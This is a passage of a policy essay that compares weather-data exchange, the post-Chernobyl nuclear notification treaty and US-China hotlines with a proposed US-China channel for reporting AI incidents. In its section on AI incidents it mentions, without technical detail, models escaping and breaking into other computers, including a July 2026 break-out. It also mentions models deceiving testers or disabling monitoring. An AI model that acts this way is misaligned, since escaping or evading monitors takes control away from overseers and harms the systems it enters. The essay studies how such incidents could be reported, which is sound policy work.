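Levinson reports in *West curbs Russia's access to weather data* that several European organisations cut off Russian users in March. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces some of the world's best predictions, had stopped sending data by the middle of the month. Britain's Met Office stopped providing aviation weather. On 21 March a spokesman for EUMETSAT, which runs European weather satellites and relays observations from many governments, was still defending free exchange. The next day, EUMETSAT suspended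 its cooperation with Roshydromet, the Russian weather service, and the licences of Russian and Belarusian users (EUMETSAT, 2022).

These organisations had different reasons. The Met Office wanted to prevent Russia from using British data in its attack. Weapons experts told Levinson that current wind readings would help anyone planning to release a chemical or biological agent. But the European Centre said it was following the spirit of the sanctions, and that its decision had nothing to do with how Russia used the data. Weather data had again become militarily sensitive, and withholding it had also become a way to punish a government.

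Even so, Russia and Western countries were still exchanging essential data in 2023, Taalas said. EUMETSAT said its decision was consistent with WMO policy. Ukraine wrote to the WMO to raise concerns about sharing data with Russia, but by late March 2022 the congress had not decided to limit the exchange. A Russian delegate attended a meeting of the WMO's executive council in February 2023. The two tiers let governments withhold some data without damaging the most important part of the exchange. They also made withholding easier, because a government could hold back second-tier data without breaking a binding rule.

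How much Russia lost is hard to judge. Interfax's *Quality of weather forecasts in Russia hasn't changed* (2022) reports that Roshydromet's head, Igor Shumakov, said on 25 March 2022 that forecasts would hardly suffer, because Russia was getting data from other satellites, mainly its own. By February 2024 Russia was receiving almost no data from Western satellites and planned to stop using it entirely by the end of the year, according to Interfax's *Russian weather monitoring service to stop using data from Western satellites* (2024). Shumakov said that Russia had largely made up for the loss. He had an obvious reason to play it down, and he acknowledged that EUMETSAT had supplied a fairly large amount of the data needed for routine forecasts.

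If Russia really has replaced the data, Western countries will have less to offer when they want to resume the exchange. Edwards argued that dependence on the shared system made it hard to leave, and a country that has learned to manage without part of the system depends on it less.

Researchers also lost data. MacNamara (2024) reported that the freeze in cooperation had cut them off from Russian stations in the Arctic, where Russia has almost half the land. The stations belonged to INTERACT, a research network separate from the daily weather exchange, so the essential data that WMO members continued to share did not replace what researchers had lost.

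### Chinese and American restrictions

China shares official weather data but restricts foreigners who collect their own. On 31 October 2023, its Ministry of State Security announced that investigators had found hundreds of illegal weather-observation sites with foreign links (Yang, 2023, *Many illegal weather data sites found*). The sites were in more than 20 provincial regions and sent readings abroad in real time.

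Officials had inspected more than 3,000 foreign-linked stations, according to KEYT, an American television station. The ministry did not name the countries involved, but said the foreign parties had no licences, had not given their data to the Chinese weather authorities and had no approval to send it abroad. It described weather data as closely linked to military and food security.

In August 2024 the ministry also accused companies with links to foreign intelligence of using wind-measurement towers to collect sensitive data near classified sites (Yang, *Crackdown on illegal data collection*, 2024). In June 2026 the ministry described a foreign buoy with weather sensors on top and an array of underwater microphones that could record the sounds of Chinese submarines (Global Times, *MSS warns of overseas spies using 'spy turtles, spy fish'*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check these accounts,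 but the worry is reasonable because a weather instrument can sit beside a spying device or hide one.

Meanwhile, China provides weather data to 153 countries and regions, according to *China's AI MAZU boosts global early warning amid rising climate risks* (Zhao and Li, 2026), a short article in the state-run China Daily. The two policies are compatible because Beijing accepts exchange as long as it decides which readings leave the country. However, a partner might need the readings Beijing has not approved to check the official ones. An AI exchange could run into the same problem if a government agreed to send reports but barred foreigners from testing its companies' models.

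US defence officials planned to stop distributing microwave readings from the military's weather satellites by the end of June 2025. Scientists use these readings to track sea ice. According to Radio Canada International's *U.S. to keep sharing satellite data, relief for sea ice researchers*, NOAA said the aim was to reduce a serious cybersecurity risk, while the Navy said the programme did not meet its requirements for modernising information technology.

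Officials postponed the cut by a month and then dropped it on 30 July. The Navy had found a way to keep providing the data after hearing from other parts of the government, according to Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025). The Navy promised to continue until the sensor failed or the programme ended in September 2026.

NSIDC, the American data centre for snow and ice, still reported gaps in the supply from late spring 2025, when the Defense Department gave processing the data a lower priority. In January 2026 NSIDC planned to move its sea-ice records to AMSR2, a Japanese satellite instrument. This case involved no dispute with a rival. The military was producing data that mattered a great deal to civilian scientists but presumably less to its own modernisation plans. A government that wants to share AI findings could face a similar problem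 if the agency that holds them has other priorities.

The United States may also have less weather data to share in future. The Trump administration has cut the next series of geostationary weather satellites, due in the 2030s, from six to four, and the number of instruments from five to two. This lowers the expected cost from $19.6 billion to $13 billion (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting*). In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found it unclear whether the new satellites would match the current ones. The cuts do not reduce what the current satellites contribute.

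### River data between upstream and downstream states

Neighbours have less reason to cooperate on river data than on weather data, because water flows one way. A downstream country needs upstream readings of rainfall and river levels to warn people about floods, but the upstream country usually gains little from downstream readings.

In the repeated-sharing model, b is then close to zero for the upstream country, so even a small cost of disclosure is enough to make it withhold data, however soon the other side would notice. The downstream country can offer a payment, p, for each round of data. If the upstream country would keep receiving the payment until its partner noticed that data were missing, the condition for lasting exchange becomes

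d^k ≥ c/p.

The payment to an upstream country must exceed what it loses by sharing its data, and the longer it could withhold data unnoticed, the larger the payment must be. A bloc well ahead of its rival in AI might be in a similar position, because it would tend to encounter dangerous capabilities first and might learn little from its rival's reports.

International rules on river data have also been weaker than those on weather data. Of the three WMO resolutions in force before 2021, only Resolution 40, on weather, required members to exchange a minimum set of data. The 2021 policy includes some core river data, but members still had to decide which river stations it would cover. Most of the other readings a neighbour needs to forecast a river's flow are only "recommended". In a 1999 resolution on water data, WMO members cited a UN convention on shared rivers that provides for "regular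 exchange of data and information". But China had voted against that convention in 1997, and India and Pakistan had abstained.

China agreed to send India readings from the Brahmaputra, which rises in Tibet and flows through India into Bangladesh. The readings were to cover each flood season, from mid-May to mid-October, and India paid for them. In August 2017, during a military standoff at Doklam in the Himalayas, India's foreign ministry said it had received no data that year. China replied in September that it was renovating its stations and could not collect the readings.

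Many Indians suspected that China was applying pressure over Doklam. The readings had been due about a month before the standoff began, which fits China's explanation better. But Bangladeshi officials said they were still getting Chinese data on the same river. China resumed sending data to India in 2018. India had seen at once that the readings were missing but could not tell why. Paying for the data had not secured the supply either, perhaps because the sum was small compared with the stakes of a border dispute.

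India is upstream of Pakistan on the Indus. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides the rivers of the Indus basin between the two countries and requires them to exchange data regularly. The treaty survived wars in 1965 and 1971. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The day after the attack, India announced that it was putting the treaty "in abeyance", and it stopped the routine exchange of river data.

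Pakistan had little river data of its own to withhold in return. The treaty had made up for this imbalance with a legal obligation, which worked only while India was willing to honour it. When severe floods threatened in August 2025, India warned Pakistan, but it described the warnings as humanitarian and sent them through its diplomats in Islamabad instead of the treaty's commissioners. This let India alert people in danger without resuming the exchange it had suspended.

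## Nuclear accident notification after Chernobyl

Reporting an AI incident is more like reporting a nuclear accident than sharing weather data, because it can embarrass the sender. A government that reports an accident at one of its own reactors admits a failure, and it can expect angry neighbours, demands for compensation and questions about its other reactors. Flood warnings seldom embarrass the government that sends them, since nobody is to blame for heavy rain.

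### From the explosion to the announcement

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. Moscow did not announce the accident, even when the authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the plant, on Sunday. Radiation levels began to rise at some Swedish monitoring stations that day, but apparently nobody in Sweden noticed until Monday.

At about 10 a.m. on Monday, staff at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on the Baltic coast, contacted Sweden's radiation authority. Workers had set off the monitors at the gate as they left, after walking across open ground. The Kyiv Post reports that managers sent around 800 people away from the plant. But nothing was wrong inside the reactor buildings, and high readings soon came in from a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast, then from Finland and Denmark.

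Swedish scientists took only about three hours to work out roughly where the radiation came from, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of very sensitive air filters that it had designed to monitor compliance with nuclear test bans. The institute heard about the radiation at Forsmark at 12:15 and analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The proportions of different radioactive substances showed that there had been a reactor accident somewhere.

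Every morning the institute also received the weather service's calculations of where the air over Stockholm had come from. That day it had come from the direction of Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out all the Swedish reactors and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. The calculations presumably relied in part on weather readings that the Soviet Union itself had sent out. If so, the daily exchange of weather data helped to expose an accident that Moscow was hiding.

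Soviet officials kept denying for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. At 9 p.m. a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement. It mentioned an accident, a damaged reactor, help for those affected and a government commission, but gave no date and did not mention radiation. The White House said the United States had apparently heard nothing through diplomatic channels, UPI (1986) reported. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not speak publicly about the accident for 18 days.

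Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, later blamed the delay on a failure to realize how big the accident was and that contamination would cross the border. That may explain some of the silence over the weekend, but not the continued delay on Monday afternoon, when Scandinavian officials were already insisting that something was badly wrong.

### How governments agreed a treaty in five months

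In 1984, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear cooperation, published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, which Soviet officials had helped to write. The guidelines made no visible difference in April 1986. When a reporter later asked Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, whether a treaty would have changed anything, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

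On 5 May the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, criticised the Soviet Union for failing to provide prompt information and called for a reporting convention. Their *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986) also affirmed that nuclear power would remain widely used. Gorbachev soon backed a notification system too. In *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, he told Blix that the sooner it started the better, but he also wanted to stop governments from using nuclear accidents to increase tension and mistrust.

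Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and had a draft by 15 August. The IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It came into force a month later because only three states had to consent.

The drafters reached agreement quickly partly because they could start from the 1984 guidelines, and because most governments with nuclear power, on both sides of the Cold War, wanted to restore public confidence in it. The drafters also left out or weakened whatever the most reluctant governments opposed.

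### What the convention requires

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the treaty's 17 short articles. They cover accidents at any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which includes reactors on warships and submarines. They also cover fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive materials used in medicine, industry, farming and research, and nuclear power sources in spacecraft.

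A state has to report an accident at one of these only if all of the following are true:

- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The release has crossed an international border or may do so.
- It "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be physically affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It can do this directly or through the IAEA, which passes the notice on to its other members. The state must promptly follow up with whatever information it has on the cause, the amount and composition of the release, how the accident is likely to develop, monitoring results, and the measures taken to protect people outside the site. It must also send current and forecast weather conditions, which other countries need to predict where the radiation will go. Each country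 must keep a contact point open at all hours.

The threshold for notification, "radiological safety significance", contains no number, and the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether it applies. Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on the threshold for this reason. The Swiss expert pointed out that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits in very different ways after Chernobyl, and would probably do the same with this threshold. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records these objections.

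Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that a state should also have to report whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own population. Under that rule, the evacuation of Pripyat would have obliged Moscow to notify other countries on 27 April, the day before the alarm at Forsmark. An evacuation is much easier for outsiders to confirm than an official's opinion about whether fallout will matter abroad. Some governments argued that the proposal went beyond what the IAEA's board had asked for, and it failed. Under the text the IAEA adopted, a government could still offer Shcherbina's excuse.

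Nuclear weapons caused the most difficulty. Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to them. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may" report accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. All five countries that then acknowledged having nuclear weapons promised to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour. A state can therefore have a legal duty to report a leak from a submarine's reactor, but only a political commitment to report one from its warheads. The French expert added that his government believed states could still withhold information for national security reasons.

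Argentina's expert also objected that the drafters had dropped an article requiring affected countries to send the IAEA their own measurements of contamination. Those measurements would have helped other countries track the radiation and check the account given by the country where the accident happened. The expert's other complaint was that the drafters had removed a clause limiting use of the information to protecting health, which would have barred governments from using a report for political or commercial ends. The convention instead lets the sender mark information as confidential. An AI company or government might want a clause like the one removed, since a rival could use an honest report to attack its reputation.

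The convention has no inspectors or penalties. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

### Quieter systems for lesser events

Few nuclear accidents come close to the notification threshold, but smaller failures are often a warning. An IAEA safety group noted in *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008) that such failures would nearly always precede a serious accident. Countries with only a few reactors have the most to gain from hearing about failures in other countries.

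The main intergovernmental system for this predates the convention. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, set it up in 1978, and the IAEA opened it to all its members with nuclear power in 1983. It is now called the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) lists the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, India, Pakistan and Iran among the system's members.

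Reporting is voluntary, and a coordinator in each country decides which events would interest other countries. For urgent events, a short preliminary report can go out within a month. The full report describes what happened, how serious it was, the causes, the repairs and the lessons. It uses standard codes so that engineers elsewhere can search for similar cases. Only people with a professional need get a password to read the reports.

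About 62 per cent of the 246 reports that members shared from 2015 to 2017 involved human error or behaviour. One pattern, which a single plant might take years to notice, was that experienced maintenance workers made up for small mistakes in written procedures, while newer workers followed the procedures as written.

Plant operators founded their own organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in May 1989 because of Chernobyl. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run over 460 reactors. They share reports of equipment failures and other events through a common database, and they inspect one another's plants, although WANO does not call these visits inspections.

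In a peer review, 15 to 20 people from plants in other countries spend two or three weeks at a power station. They compare it with the industry's best practice, not with national regulations, and leave a confidential report on what to improve. The first team went to Paks in Hungary in 1992. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO moved towards a review every four years with a follow-up after two, according to its *Peer review*. WANO has since started giving members feedback about every quarter.

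### What confidentiality buys and costs

Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, explained in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that secrecy lets operators discuss their plants' weaknesses without publicity at home or interference from regulators. He said operators compete in their markets but are "hostages of each other", because one serious accident would damage them all. He kept in regular contact with both the Russian and the Ukrainian operator during the war in Ukraine.

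A little arithmetic shows why confidentiality can matter so much. Suppose that admitting an accident in public costs a government or company c, and that getting caught hiding it costs c plus a further e. If the chance of getting caught is q, hiding costs q(c + e) on average. Leaving aside any benefit from sharing, admission is cheaper when

q ≥ c / (c + e).

If c and e are both 10, reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is at least 50 per cent. If a confidential report carries a loss of only 2, that threshold falls to 2/20, or 10 per cent. Confidentiality can therefore lead to reports of events that outsiders would probably never have found.

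The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell how well the system works. Members of the NEA and IAEA system filed 231 reports in 1985 but have filed only about 80 a year recently, about one for every five or six reactors. Plants may have become safer, coordinators more selective, or members less open. The NEA and IAEA warn against using the number of reports as a measure of safety. They also found that some events resembled ones from earlier years, which suggests that plants had not always acted on the reports they had read.

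Confidentiality can also protect an operator that ignores a known danger. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* reports that Laurent Stricker, who chaired WANO at the time of Fukushima, proposed ending its duty of confidentiality to plants that failed to fix problems reviewers had flagged. That would put pressure on bad operators, but it might also make plants less frank with reviewers. More than a decade later, Engkvist still defended keeping information confidential from the public and regulators.

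### How well countries have reported since

Japan reported promptly in 2011. On 11 March, the day of the tsunami, its nuclear regulator told the IAEA that the Fukushima Daiichi plant was on heightened alert, before anyone had detected a release. But this was an easy test of whether a state will report an accident, because the tsunami was world news and the Japanese government could not have hidden an emergency at a large coastal plant for long.

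In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations in several European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms only through nuclear fission, but no country reported an accident. By November, French researchers had used the measurements in an atmospheric model to trace the release to the Volga and Ural regions of Russia, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*.

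A later study, based on more than 1,300 readings, concluded that the most likely source was Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses used nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, has always denied any accident there, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. In April 2018, an international commission that Russia had appointed decided that the data were insufficient to confirm a source, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

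The evidence against Mayak is strong, but Russia may not have broken the convention even if the ruthenium came from there. The quantities that reached Europe were very small, and a government could argue that they had no safety significance for other countries. European scientists could find the likely source without Russia's help, but they could not make Russia explain what had gone wrong, which is what operators of other reprocessing plants would most want to know. Monitoring inside the suspected country is less dependable, since several Russian stations stopped transmitting data after another accident in 2019.

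### Which AI incidents leave traces

Fallout lands on other countries' soil, where their own instruments can measure it. AI incidents vary much more in what outsiders can see.

| Incident | Evidence outside the developer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into another organisation's computers | The victim's network records | Whether an AI did it, and whose |
| A publicly available model helps a user commit a crime | The user's devices and messages; anyone can test the model | How often it happens, and what the developer knew |
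| An open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, has a dangerous ability | Anyone can download and test it | Whether the developer knew before release |
| A model deceives its testers or disables monitoring inside a company | None, unless staff talk | Whether it happened at all |
| Testers find that an unreleased model could help make a weapon | None, unless staff talk | Whether the ability exists |

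The July 2026 break-out moved from one row of this table to another when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, which had its own records. If the models had stopped earlier, news of the escape might have depended on OpenAI choosing to disclose it. Even after the attack, American companies held the evidence. China would have had its own evidence only if the models had entered computers in China.

The source of an AI incident is also harder to trace. The Swedish scientists could identify a reactor accident from the mixture of substances on a filter, then follow the wind backwards to find where it came from. An intruder on a network can pass through rented machines in several countries, and the victim may be unable to tell an escaped model from a human hacker using AI.

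This confusion could give the sender a reason to report. Nobody in Stockholm thought Chernobyl was an attack on Sweden, but a government that finds an American or Chinese model inside its power grid may well suspect one. A warning that the model has escaped could prevent retaliation, as political hotlines are meant to. It would have to arrive quickly, and the recipient would have to believe it, which is difficult because a real attacker could send the same message.

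A threshold based on harm across borders, like the one in the 1986 convention, would suit break-ins reasonably well, because the victim's evidence would put some pressure on the other side to report. But it would not cover most of what happens inside the companies, including near misses that might warn of a disaster. In the arithmetic above, q is close to zero for these events, so fear of discovery will not produce many reports, even if they are confidential. Companies would need to gain something from reporting, such as access to other companies' reports, or their governments would have to require it.

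Members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) have a reason to share safety information, since an accident anywhere threatens the whole industry. AI companies may not feel the same way until one of them has an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, and some might expect to profit from a rival's disgrace. They also risk more by sharing, since a report on how a model escaped reveals far more than one on a faulty diesel generator. Nuclear regulators can usually order a plant to report an event to them before they decide what to send abroad. Governments may lack that power over AI companies.

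## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have each published one sentence about their channel for AI incidents, whereas the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents has 17 articles. Neither government has said which incidents it would report, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that the channel was working.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced a way to report AI accidents.

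The subject came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides also discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it.

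On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier for economic policy, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", as Sedensky (2026) noted in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. China's commerce ministry later called these talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

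Trump sounded less interested. On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he said that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The announcement is compatible with his remark, since a channel for reporting accidents does not restrict what anyone may build.

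Bessent described the plan again on 10 November, at a New York gala for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to cover assessing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

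The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., Guangming Online, 2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or the incident channel.

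The next day, Bessent told CNBC about another commitment. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then described the agreement as covering every "major military operation". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both versions. The second is much narrower, since armies make many small decisions for every major operation. The Chinese account refers to human control in general, without mentioning military decisions.

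On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round of the dialogue only as "set for November". By early December, there was no public sign that the round had taken place. Washington might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that round, but it settled none of the details the channel needs.

### Two versions of one agreement

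The White House published the American text late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
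| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. However, the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting uses the phrase only when reporting what Trump said.

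The difference may be harmless, since the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. But researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Under that definition, an "SI incident" might exclude most or all of the accidents of 2026. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing case could argue that the model was not capable enough to count. The vague threshold in the 1986 convention creates a similar loophole.

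The wording also changed from Bessent's "notification mechanism" to "communication channel" by the time the two governments published their texts. A notification mechanism implies a duty to report, but neither text includes one, and a communication channel could simply be a number to call with questions.

The two governments also disagree about where a bilateral channel fits into AI governance. Two days after the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejects global rules, but both governments accept a bilateral channel, perhaps because it commits neither to the other's view.

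### What remains undecided

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify what makes an incident serious enough to report, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. The statements also do not specify what a report should contain.

The most detailed public list of aims comes from the Chinese side. In October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that the two countries planned to work on specific issues in November. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which events to report, how soon and with what information, and what should happen when a side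 fails to report.

Yuyuan Tantian's proposal is not an official negotiating position, but it goes further than anything Bessent has described publicly. Bessent has emphasised fast warnings. Yuyuan Tantian also proposes a record of past cases, so that regulators can learn how the risks develop. Nuclear safety has separate systems for alerts and detailed reports. A single AI channel might do both jobs badly, because a warning has to go out before anyone understands the cause, while a useful case study has to wait until someone does.

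Choosing the right officials for the channel is difficult. The talks have so far run through the US Treasury and the Chinese vice premier for economic policy, and neither would normally be the first to hear that a model had escaped. NASA had a similar problem with its Soviet counterparts in the 1960s. Attaching AI to trade consultations gives it regular meetings and the attention of senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

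According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to alert each other and no common understanding of how to respond to an alert, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Analysts disagree about how much trust the countries need before they can settle these questions. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that a notification system does not require strategic trust first, only that both countries acknowledge they are vulnerable. Sun is probably right about short warnings, which reveal little and which the sender wants the other side to have, while Chen's view fits detailed reports better. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution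 suggests starting in between, with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he too expects distrust to hinder sharing.

### What earlier hotlines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and had it running by the end of August. The line carried only text, and each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hasty mistranslation. Operators sent test messages every hour.

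Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the line during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. An AI alert would have much the same purpose if an American model accidentally got into Chinese computers.

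The 1963 hotline between the US and the Soviet Union had no rule about when to use it until 1971, when the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In 1987 they agreed to add permanent offices for routine notices, such as those about missile launches. The hotline could start without a definition of an incident because it connected national leaders, who could tell for themselves when a war was close. An AI channel would need a definition because it would depend on engineers and duty officers to recognise an incident.

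The American experience with China is less encouraging. The two countries set up a line between their presidents in 1998. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake a year later, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, the US ambassador struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to answer. The two defence ministries agreed on their own line in 2008, but in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

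Part of the explanation may be that Chinese officers cannot speak to foreigners in a crisis until the political leadership has decided what to say. Beijing may also suspect that a dependable line would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near its coast. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. The lines have worked better when relations were good, which is when the two countries need them least. ABC News reported that the two countries also agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

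An AI channel could avoid some of this by carrying written messages. Somebody in Beijing would still have to read an American warning, but would not have to answer a telephone and improvise. Sending a warning would be harder, because a Chinese official would need permission to admit an accident to the United States, and the record gives little reason to expect that permission within hours. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written by staff at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

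### Whether anyone would believe a warning

Suppose a government finds a rival's AI model inside its power grid and initially puts the probability of a deliberate attack at p. If the intrusion was an accident, the rival sends a warning in time with probability h. If it was an attack, the rival sends a false warning with probability f, to delay retaliation. Once a warning arrives, the probability of an attack is

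pf / (pf + (1 − p)h).

If none arrives, it is

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − h)).

The table uses invented numbers, with p at 80 per cent throughout.

| Real accidents that bring a timely warning (h) | Attacks that bring a false one (f) | Probability of attack after a warning | Probability of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 57% | 97% |
| 50% | 30% | 71% | 85% |
| 90% | 5% | 18% | 97% |

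A warning is most useful when the recipient thinks the sender would rarely lie. A history of honest messages might create that belief, because one discovered lie would ruin a channel the sender wants to keep. The two sides would build little history if they exchanged few messages, which is an argument for using the channel for minor incidents too.

The channel also makes silence more alarming. If a channel usually works, silence raises the victim's estimate of the probability of an attack from 80 per cent to 97 per cent, whereas without a channel the estimate would stay at 80 per cent. A government that gives no warning because its own company has not yet reported the accident could therefore be worse off than if the channel did not exist.

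### Which domestic reports could feed the channel

Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the notification plan gave no role to private companies. The main laws that might make companies report accidents to a government set widely different deadlines.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
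| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | State government | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Cyberspace regulators and, for critical infrastructure, its supervisors and the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators |

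No US federal law requires AI developers to report incidents of this kind. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to. If a model escaped, its developer could meet California's normal deadline by reporting two weeks after discovering the escape, and the federal government might still not be told. The European code sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, but the report would go to the EU, which is not part of the channel.

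California's law also defines "critical safety incidents" narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A company could probably argue that most of the 2026 break-ins fell below these thresholds.

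The Chinese rules require much faster reporting, but they cover harm to networks and data, not AI as such. The deadlines apply only to incidents above a certain severity, such as a leak of at least a million people's personal data. Whoever operates the affected network must report the incident. If a Chinese model broke into an American company but left its developer's own systems undamaged, the developer might not have to report it under these rules. If an accident did damage networks in China, Beijing could know the same day and would then decide whether to tell Washington.

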